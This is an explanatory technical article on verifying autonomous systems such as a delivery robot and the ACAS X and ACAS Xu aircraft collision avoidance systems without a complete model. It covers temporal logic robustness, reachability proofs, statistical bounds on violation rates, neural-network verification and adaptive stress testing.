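# Verifying autonomous systems without a complete model: statistical and structural methods

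## What verification asks for, and what is lost without a model

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers verify computer chips, railway signals and aircraft controls, and they increasingly have to verify systems that choose their own actions, such as driverless cars, drones and software agents. The most demanding kind, formal verification, starts from a mathematical model of the system and proves that every behaviour of the model meets the requirement. Many autonomous systems have no usable model, so engineers have to rely on recorded runs, partial knowledge of the system, or both, and the conclusions they can draw differ in kind from a proof.

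"Verification" is commonly used in two senses. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word for proving that a system meets its requirements, and calls the testing of full prototypes in simulated surroundings "validation". *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box verification" for scoring recorded runs of a robot against a list of rules, which is much closer to testing. To interpret a claim that someone verified a system, a reader therefore needs to know what they knew about the system, what they sampled and what they assumed.

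### A robot, a wall and a rule

As an example, a small delivery robot drives down a corridor towards a wall and has to brake in time. The *system* is the robot, including its sensors, its brakes and the program that controls them. The *environment* is everything else that affects the outcome, such as the wall, the floor and anything spilled on it. The *state* at any moment consists of two numbers, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. A *trace* is the sequence of states recorded during one run. A *specification* is a precise statement of the required behaviour, and a *model* is a mathematical description that lets us work out which states can follow which.

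"The robot must stop before the wall" is not yet a specification, because it lacks a distance and a deadline. Suppose the owner settles on two rules for the four seconds after braking starts. The robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the wall throughout, and its speed must fall to 0.1 metres per second or less at some point.

Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time, which Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Its smallest statements are inequalities, such as d − 0.5 ≥ 0. "And", "or" and "not" join them, and so do operators for time: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until", each with an interval attached. The owner's two rules become

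G[0,4] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0) and F[0,4] (0.1 − v ≥ 0).

The language can also express longer patterns. In one example from Maler and Ničković, whenever a trigger fires, the absolute value of a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

STL also assigns each trace a score, called robustness, that measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates the specification. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives rules for computing it, starting with the innermost parts of the formula. The score of an inequality is the margin by which it holds or fails. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "not" flips the sign, "always" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

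In two runs, the robot starts braking 3.5 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second. It slows by 1 metre per second every second on a dry floor, but by only 0.625 on a wet one.

| Seconds after braking starts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor: distance (m) | 3.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Dry floor: speed (m/s) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor: distance (m) | 3.50 | 1.81 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
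| Wet floor: speed (m/s) | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 |

On the dry floor, the smallest value of d − 0.5 is 1.0, so the distance rule scores 1.0. The largest value of 0.1 − v is 0.1, so the stopping rule scores 0.1. The specification as a whole takes the lower score, 0.1. On the wet floor, the distance rule scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.2 and the stopping rule again scores 0.1, so the specification scores −0.2. The robot never touches the wall on the wet floor, but it comes 20 centimetres closer than the specification allows.

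The sign of the score is reliable. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* states as a theorem that a positive value implies that the trace satisfies the specification and a negative value implies that it violates it. The theorem does not cover a value of exactly zero, which Sakano and colleagues count as satisfaction. The size of the score is harder to interpret, because the recipe compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. The dry run's 0.1, for example, comes from the speed rule and hides a metre of spare distance. Sakano and colleagues therefore interpret robustness one rule at a time. Rescaling the variables also helps, as Corso and colleagues point out, but it requires their ranges, which the tester may not know.

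### What a proof from a model covers

A score applies to one trace, but a proof must cover all possible traces. Suppose the builder knows that the robot is always moving at exactly 2 metres per second when it starts braking, that it always starts between 3.2 and 3.5 metres from the wall, and that its deceleration always stays between 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second squared. Together with the laws of motion, these facts form a model with infinitely many possible runs, so the builder cannot test every run.

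Reachability analysis handles all the model's runs together. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set as all the states the system can reach within a given time, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed disturbance. The methods it surveys begin with the whole set of starting states, compute where the system could be after a short time step, and repeat from there. For the robot, the calculation can be done by hand. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, which gives 2.5 metres with the weakest braking and 2.0 with the strongest. The robot therefore comes to rest between 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 metres from the wall. It never gets within 0.5 metres of the wall, and the slowest stop takes 2.5 seconds, so every run of the model satisfies both rules.

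The exact reachable set of a realistic system usually cannot be computed. For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in finite time whether the system reaches a given state. Software therefore computes an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains every reachable state. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, every run is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because a coarse calculation might put the robot's closest approach at 0.4 metres when the true figure is 0.7. A barrier certificate can establish safety without computing the set step by step. It is a function of the state whose values show that no run can pass from the starting states to the unsafe ones.

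Model checking does the same job for models with a finite number of states, such as one that divides the robot's distance and speed into small steps. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes it as an intelligent exhaustive search. In its simplest form, the program marks the starting states, then every state that can follow them, and continues until it finds no new states. If a marked state breaks the specification, most model checkers print the path that led there.

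*Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course (Katoen, 2007), gives a good example of what such a search can find. Three small programs share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. The model checker found that x can fall below 0, although the programs seem to keep it between 0 and 200. When x is 200, the subtracting program checks that x is positive, the third program resets x to 0, and the subtraction then takes x to −1. A tester could run the three programs for a long time without producing that order of events.

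Exhaustive search is hard to scale because a system of n components with m states each can have m^n states. Ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion. Clarke and colleagues call this the state explosion problem. Compact ways of representing large sets of states have let model checkers handle systems with more than 10^120 states, mainly circuits and protocols with a regular structure.

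On the wet floor, the robot's deceleration was 0.625, below the model's range of 0.8 to 1.0, and the robot broke the distance rule. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that deceleration never falls below 0.8, so it doesn't apply on the wet floor. Verification of this kind, in Katoen's words, is "only as good as the model of the system".

A model that omits some of the real system's behaviours is dangerous because it produces false assurance, whereas extra behaviours lead only to false alarms. Clarke and colleagues cite a theorem that if a simplified model allows every behaviour of a detailed one, then whatever holds for all behaviours of the simplified model also holds for the detailed one. However, the theorem relates only the two models, so it cannot establish whether a physical robot does things that neither model includes. Althoff and colleagues describe a partial remedy called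 conformance checking, which tests whether a model reproduces all the recorded behaviour of the real system. This would expose the wet-floor problem if the recordings included a run on a wet floor.

### Why there may be no model

Models are easiest to obtain for chips, because designers can generate an exact finite model from the design files. In the same Turing lecture, Sifakis wrote that nobody knew how to build equally faithful models of systems that combine hardware and software, and that engineers validated even a single node of a wireless sensor network by testing prototypes or improvising simulations. Autonomous systems add further difficulties.

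Learned components are one case. Suppose the robot estimates its distance to the wall with a camera and a neural network. All of the network's weights are available for inspection. But according to Corso and colleagues, analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, while networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large. The specification is also a problem, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a wall two metres away.

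Sometimes a good description of the system exists but the verifier cannot see it, for example because the code is proprietary. Sakano and colleagues designed their method for this situation, in which a regulator has to judge a robot by its observable behaviour alone.

The physics of a system, even of a wheel on a wet floor, can also be hard to model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) observes that the available models are typically either simplified, and so incomplete, or too complex to use. The system's surroundings add to the difficulty. Whether a car meets the requirement "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" depends on pedestrians as much as on the car, and nobody has a complete model of pedestrians. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable physical environments among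 the main obstacles to verification. Its case studies include an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe through ocean currents, without satellite positioning, using a neural network to interpret its sonar.

An obvious response is to learn a model from data and then verify it, which Samari and colleagues call the indirect approach. However, the mismatch between the learned model and the real system is hard to measure, especially when the system is nonlinear. Direct methods derive a guarantee from the data without a model, but they still have to justify a conclusion about runs that nobody has observed.

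An analyst's choice of verification methods depends on how much usable information they have about the system. A *white box* is a system whose workings are fully known, a *black box* is one where only the inputs and outputs can be observed, and a *gray box* lies in between. Corso and colleagues also call a system a black box if it has a model that is too complex to reason about. The label therefore depends on the analyst as well as the system. The delivery robot is a white box to a builder who knows its equations, a gray box to an engineer who has the braking program but no description of the floor, and a black box to an inspector who can only watch it drive.

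### Four kinds of result

A successful check can produce a proof for all behaviours, a bound on probability, a proof that depends on a structural assumption, or a counterexample.

The robot's reachable set gave a **proof for all behaviours**, meaning that no run of the model breaks the specification. The proof involves no probability, but it depends entirely on the model.

A tester can establish a **bound on the violation probability** without knowing how the system works internally. The violation probability is the chance that a new run, drawn from a stated distribution of situations, breaks the specification. The tester claims with confidence 1 − δ that this probability is at most ε. The bound does not show which runs fail, even if every failure happens on a wet floor.

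A **proof under a structural assumption** replaces the full model with one general fact about the system. Suppose the inspector wants to cover every starting speed from 0 to 2 metres per second, always from 3.5 metres away, and that the robot's brakes behave the same way each time. The inspector divides the speeds into 20 cells, each 0.1 wide, and runs the robot once from the middle of each cell. Suppose the inspector also knows that the stopping point moves by at most 2.5 metres for each metre per second of change in starting speed, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. Every speed lies within 0.05 of a tested one, so its stopping point lies within 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125 metres of a measured one. If all 20 test runs end at least 0.625 metres from the wall, the robot keeps the distance rule at every speed in the range, with no ε or δ.

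The inspector has to get the figure of 2.5 from somewhere, and the proof fails if that figure is too low. Another difficulty, which Samari and colleagues note, is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of quantities that vary. With six quantities and 20 cells for each, the inspector needs 64 million runs. Other assumptions require fewer tests when they hold. For some systems, a single sufficiently varied recording determines the behaviour. For others, the proof can rely largely on an ordering, such as when a faster start never leaves the robot further from the wall. Engineers who combine several components often state such conditions as contracts, which pair assumptions about a component's inputs with the guarantees that hold when those assumptions are met.

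A **counterexample** is a single trace that violates the specification, such as the wet run. Falsification is the deliberate search for counterexamples. Finding one shows that the system violates the specification, at least in the setting where the run took place, but an unsuccessful search proves nothing by itself. A finite trace can refute "never closer than 0.5 metres" but not "stops eventually", because the robot might still stop later. A finite trace can refute the owner's stopping rule because the rule sets a deadline of four seconds.

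### How many clean runs support a bound

Suppose an inspector knows nothing about the robot's insides and watches n runs. All of them satisfy the specification. What follows?

Let p be the robot's true violation probability, which the inspector does not know. One run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Now suppose the robot is worse than the inspector is willing to accept, so that p is greater than ε. Then the chance of n clean runs is less than (1 − ε)^n. The inspector picks n large enough that

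(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ,

and declares p ≤ ε only if all n runs are clean. Whatever the true p, this procedure leads to a false declaration with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the inspector needs 2,995 clean runs. Sakano and colleagues recorded 100 traces from their policy for a racing game. That many clean runs would support only ε ≈ 0.03 at the same confidence.

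ε concerns how often the robot will break the rules, and δ concerns how likely the procedure was to pass a robot that it should have failed. Samari and colleagues connect the two with the phrase "probably approximately correct" from learning theory, in which "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of runs from 2,995 to 6,905, whereas cutting ε by the same factor of fifty would raise it to about 150,000.

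This is why "verified with 99.9% confidence" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it means δ = 0.001 and leaves ε unspecified. With ε = 0.05, 135 clean runs are enough to make the claim, and the robot may still break the rules in one run out of twenty. Somebody else might use the same words loosely to mean ε = 0.001 with δ = 0.05, which takes 22 times as many runs. Even with ε = 0.001, a robot that makes a hundred runs a day could break the rules every ten days on average without exceeding the bound.

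δ bounds the probability that a bad robot passes, not the probability that a robot which passed is bad. Suppose all of a factory's robots have p = 0.002, twice the permitted level. About one in 400 would get through 2,995 runs without a violation, and the inspector's declaration would be false for every robot that passed. The guarantee still holds, because the procedure rarely passes a bad robot. To calculate how likely a robot that passed is to be good, one would also need to know how p varies among the robots the factory sends.

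### Runs with failures

When k of the n runs violate the specification, the standard tool is an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its upper end, p_U, is the violation probability at which k or fewer violations would have a chance of only δ/2. Its lower end, p_L, is the one at which k or more would have a chance of only δ/2:

Σ_{i=0..k} C(n,i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = δ/2

Σ_{i=k..n} C(n,i) · p_L^i · (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = δ/2

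Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. If k = 0, the lower end is 0, and if k = n, the upper end is 1. The interval contains the true p with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever p is. An inspector who wants only an upper bound replaces δ/2 with δ in the upper equation. For k = 0, this gives (1 − p_U)^n = δ, the formula for clean runs.

One violation in 2,995 runs gives a 95% interval from about 0.0000085 to 0.0019. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.0016, compared with 0.001 when there are no violations. An inspector who wants to tolerate one violation and still claim ε = 0.001 needs about 4,740 runs, and has to choose that number before starting. Adding runs only after a violation gives the robot another chance to pass, which the formula does not account for, so the true error rate rises above δ. If the engineers repair the fault instead, the repaired robot is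 a different system, and the count starts again from zero.

### What independence requires

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. For the result to apply in practice, this should be the operating distribution, which is the probability distribution of situations the system meets in real use. Both requirements are easy to miss.

Suppose the floor is wet one day in fifty, and the robot violates the distance rule in every run on a wet floor and in no other. Then p is 0.02, twenty times the inspector's ε. The inspector makes 100 runs a day for 30 days. If all 3,000 runs were independent, a clean record would be practically impossible. But the floor is wet or dry for a whole day at a time, so the inspector has sampled only 30 days. The robot passes if all 30 are dry, which has a probability of 0.98^30, or about 55%, even though the test's nominal error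 rate is 5%.

Independent runs are hard to produce because each must start afresh in newly drawn conditions. Samari and colleagues therefore regard methods of this kind as suited mainly to simulators, where restarting is easy. The bound then applies to the simulated robot. How far it carries over to the real one depends on the simulation gap, the difference between a system's behavior in a simulator and in the world, and more simulated runs will not narrow that gap. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on a physical rig revealed the limits of the hardware.

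## Aircraft collision avoidance: proof from a model and search in a simulator

Large airliners carry a computer that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The first such system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), dates from the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), and the standards body RTCA accepted it as the replacement in September 2018. While ACAS X was in development, one group of researchers used a mathematical model to prove where its advice was safe, and another searched for failures in a simulator. A prototype for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, became a standard test problem for proofs about neural networks.

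### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The specification requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Engineers call a violation a *near mid-air collision*. They call the aircraft carrying the system the *ownship* and the other one the *intruder*.

Every second, the airliner version either issues one of 16 vertical instructions, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or reports "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot. It chooses among these using a table of scores rather than hand-written rules. To build the table, its designers described an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for each possible action. They assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each alert. An optimisation program then calculated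 a score for every action at every point on a grid of states. In flight, the computer interpolates between the scores at the grid points nearest the current state and picks the action with the best score. It also calculates scores that adjust the choice near the ground or when both aircraft carry the system.

The designers of ACAS X penalised alerts because pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. The policy that scores best may therefore allow a rare collision if preventing it would take too many alerts. Some collisions are also unavoidable, for example when two aircraft are already head-on and too close to manoeuvre. So nobody could prove that ACAS X prevents every near mid-air collision, only in which situations its advice is safe.

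### Proving which advice is safe

The score table was too large to analyse directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore first worked with the ACAS X development team to determine the situations in which each instruction would be safe, regardless of which system issued it. They then compared those situations with the table.

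The model assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship also flies straight when seen from above, but it can change its vertical speed. The pilot starts to comply with an instruction within a fixed delay of up to five seconds, accelerating vertically at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches the instructed vertical speed.

Suppose the ownship is flying level and an intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second. The instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. At a quarter of g, or about 8 feet per second squared, the ownship takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet. From then on, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet after t seconds, so it has gained 100 feet after about 5.56 seconds. The intruder must still be 500 feet away then, so the instruction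 is safe if the intruder starts at least 800 × 5.56 + 500 feet away, or about 4,950 feet. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before reacting needs another 4,000 feet. The researchers' calculation is more cautious because it allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

A pilot who climbs harder than instructed only ends up further above this intruder, so if the slowest permitted climb avoids a near mid-air collision, every permitted climb does. The *safe region* is the set of all intruder positions for which the slowest permitted climb avoids such a collision.

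Pilots receive new instructions at separate moments, while the aircraft move continuously. A model with both kinds of change is called a hybrid system. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof to study how engineers can safely rewrite such models, gives the theorem in a compact form. With L standing for "the intruder is in the safe region of the current instruction", it reads:

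(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part in square brackets is a small program. ACAS X either picks a new instruction that passes the test L or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies with the instruction, and the aircraft move according to their differential equations. The star means that these steps can repeat any number of times. The formula means that if the encounter starts in a safe region and the constants in "init" make sense, no run of the program leads to a near mid-air collision.

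Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Unlike the reachability calculation for the delivery robot, the proof leaves the closing speed, the pilot's delay and the size of the forbidden zone as symbols, so it holds for any values the designers choose later. Keeping these quantities symbolic requires a great deal of algebra. In a longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report that most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables.

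### Comparing the proof with the real table

The definition of a safe region refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but makes the definition slow to test. So the researchers also described each region's boundary with ordinary inequalities, and proved that these are equivalent to the original definition. Checking a table entry then takes only a little arithmetic.

The check covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% were counterexamples, where the table's instruction failed the safety condition but another instruction would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes both points where the table's instruction was provably safe and points where no instruction was, so it does not measure how often the table is safe.

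In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 50 feet per second, while an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet horizontally after about 22 seconds. If nobody intervenes, they pass through the same altitude well before then and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. The table's instruction was "do not climb". A pilot who levels off gains another 155 feet, while the intruder descends to 89 feet above the ownship's original altitude, leaving 66 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the table's poor estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers set about improving that estimate. The development team had independently found a very similar case through simulation.

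Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious. The safety condition assumes that the pilot follows the first instruction forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an instruction within seconds. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore also tested the weaker condition that a later instruction could still prevent the collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply they assumed the pilot would react. In one of these cases, both aircraft are descending and the instruction is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order adds only 500 feet per minute to the ownship's current rate, which is too little to avoid the intruder, but a climb would have avoided it.

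The theorem covers any instruction that passes the test, at any point in space, but the comparison with ACAS X covers only the grid points of its table. ACAS X interpolates between these points, so an instruction can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. The comparison also leaves out sensor errors and the scores that ACAS X calculates in flight, so the researchers describe it as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later extended this line of proof to hybrid games, in which players with opposing aims control different parts of the system.

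### Checking the compressed networks

ACAS Xu instructs an unmanned aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous instruction and the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude. It takes five numbers (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of the five instructions, and the system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

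The networks give an answer for every combination of inputs, including infinitely many that nobody has tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that tries to prove a statement about all the inputs in a given range by searching for one that violates it. If the program can show that no such input exists, the statement is proved.

Each network has 300 internal nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of earlier values and then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without ReLU, the network would be a set of linear equations, which the simplex method handles quickly. Each ReLU has two cases, so checking every combination could require solving as many as 2^300 linear problems. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

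Reluplex avoids most of the cases by letting the ReLUs be wrong for a while. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that sends its input x to two nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and adds the results. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output of at least 0.5? The program proceeds as follows:

1. It sets every value to 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
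2. The two nodes must add up to the output, so it raises the first node's result to 0.5.
3. That node's incoming value is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The program raises it to 0.5.
4. The incoming value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second node then receives −0.5 and correctly returns 0.

Every rule now holds, so the program has found its answer without splitting any node into cases. On the real networks, it splits a node into two cases only after repairing that node five times. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

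The researchers tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Five of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" never has the best score | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
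| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous instruction. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours in total. The program used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, so a wrong answer is unlikely but not ruled out.

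### Why the network properties did not settle safety

The first property in the table covers only encounters in which a near mid-air collision is inevitable whatever the network's output, if the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the aircraft are flying almost straight at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The gap therefore shrinks by at least 1,940 feet per second, and the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about a dozen feet to the side. The property also permits a turn in the wrong direction.

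These properties are called *open-loop* because they concern a single calculation by a network. Whether aircraft collide depends on the *closed loop*, in which each instruction moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the next input. Katz and colleagues had identified the link between advice and actual avoidance as future work, and Bak and Tran (2022) studied it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

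The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that turned immediately and exactly as instructed, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A real system would have to cope with much more, so it should at least be safe under these favorable conditions.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position, heading, speed and previous instruction. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those earlier states, and kept only the states that would have produced the required instruction. They repeated this second by second until no earlier states remained, which meant no encounter could end in that cell, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on. In the second case, they had found a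 complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

The method rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of states finite. As a result, it only has to run a network, not reason about its internal nodes, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, a proof covers the system with rounding, which differs slightly from the original.

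The search found collisions in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions without rounding, the original networks also produced near mid-air collisions. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind an ownship that is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the ownship back into that path. In another, the instruction changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

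Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed. They proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe when the ownship flies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The original system had another collision just below that range, at 964 feet per second. The proof would apply to a real aircraft only if engineers built the rounding step into the system, and only as far as the ideal flying conditions hold. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second.

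Bak and Tran then simulated random encounters for comparison. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 150 million runs produced about 1,700 collisions, roughly one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, another 150 million runs produced about seven. In the same-altitude collisions, the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

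An inspector who watched 2,995 of the same-altitude encounters would have had about a 97% chance of seeing no collision. After seeing none, the inspector would have declared, with 95% confidence, that the violation probability was at most 0.001. That would have been true, but the networks would still have contained a fault that turns an aircraft back into danger. Bak and Tran drew the random encounters evenly from the whole range of speeds and angles, so the rate of one in 88,000 is a poor guide to the rate in real traffic. Their results also apply to an early prototype and do not show that the version of ACAS X that RTCA accepted has these faults.

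### Where neural-network verification stands

Researchers are still extending Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. The paper still cites the nine-year-old ACAS Xu results, on networks of 300 nodes, as evidence that the technique could work on real networks.

Images pose another difficulty besides size, because no formula gives the right answer for an image as it can for the distances and speeds in ACAS Xu. A common substitute is *local robustness*, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance δ of a chosen one. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points of one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. They could prove a similar property for all inputs only on small networks. Local robustness also doesn't establish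 that the answer is right, since a network that consistently mistakes a wall for open floor would pass.

Bak and Tran's method can handle large networks, but each additional input multiplies the number of rounded states. It therefore suits controllers with a few inputs but not those that take camera images with thousands of pixels.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Falsification needs only a simulator that the tester can run. The tester decides which variables, called disturbances, can change, such as the wind or the other pilot's manoeuvres. An optimisation program chooses a set of disturbances, runs the simulator and calculates the robustness of the resulting trace. It then tries disturbances that might lower the robustness, aiming for a negative value.

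For two aircraft with horizontal separation h and vertical separation v, the rules for robustness turn the specification into

minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100).

The score uses the maximum because the aircraft are safe if either separation is large enough. Suppose the lowest value in a run occurs when the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically. The score is then max(200, 50) = 200. If the next run scores 120, the program has moved closer to a failure and continues searching in that direction. Random testing would treat both runs simply as passes.

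The lowest score often belongs to a bizarre event. An approaching car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving system could prevent the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues wanted failures that developers should worry about. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore search for the *most likely* failure. If p(x_t | s_t) is the probability density of disturbance x_t in state s_t, the aim is to

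maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure.

The search is a game in which a learning program, the adversary, plays against the collision avoidance system by choosing the disturbances. The adversary receives a reward at each step. While the run continues, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density, so less likely disturbances earn less. If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, the adversary receives a fixed bonus. If it ends without one, the adversary receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. With a large enough bonus, the adversary first learns to cause a near mid-air collision and then looks for a more likely way to cause one.

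Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum that the adversary can accumulate step by step. For example, a failure that requires three one-in-ten events contributes 3 × ln 0.1, or about −6.9. One that requires a single one-in-a-hundred event contributes ln 0.01, or about −4.6, so the adversary selects it for its higher total.

ACAS X was a black box in these tests because the FAA had supplied it as a compiled program that hid its internal state. The adversary therefore chose the *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator, instead of setting the disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the adversary could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a practical reason for using seeds: they make it unnecessary to explicitly control each of the simulator's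 models of sensors, aircraft and pilots.

To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices made so far. Each round follows a promising branch, eventually adds a new seed and completes the run at random. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate for every choice along the way. When picking among seeds it has already tried at some point in the tree, the program takes the one with the highest value of

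Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the program tried that seed there and c is a constant. The second term is large for neglected seeds, which prevents the search from settling too early on the first good branch.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues used a statistical model based on US radar data to set up 100 two-aircraft encounters, choosing starting positions likely to lead to a conflict. The sensors were perfect, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. Only the pilots' own manoeuvres were random. The adversary searched each encounter for 2,000 rounds and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. In 100 encounters with three aircraft, it found 25.

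These figures do not estimate how often ACAS X fails, because the adversary was designed to cause collisions and some of its successes required very strange flying. In ordinary random simulations of about 6 million encounters, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about 0.00017 with a later version of ACAS X and 0.00022 with TCAS.

The useful result was a list of ways the system could fail. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb while above the intruder began climbing from below it. In others, a pilot initially moved against the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. ACAS X could guard against some of these cases by alerting earlier, but it would then interrupt pilots more often in harmless encounters.

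A more troubling three-aircraft failure involved coordination. Two aircraft coordinate by agreeing on which will climb and which will descend. With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately, and all three can receive contradictory messages. They then all follow the same vertical rate and gain no separation. The developers of both ACAS X and TCAS already knew of this problem and were working on it.

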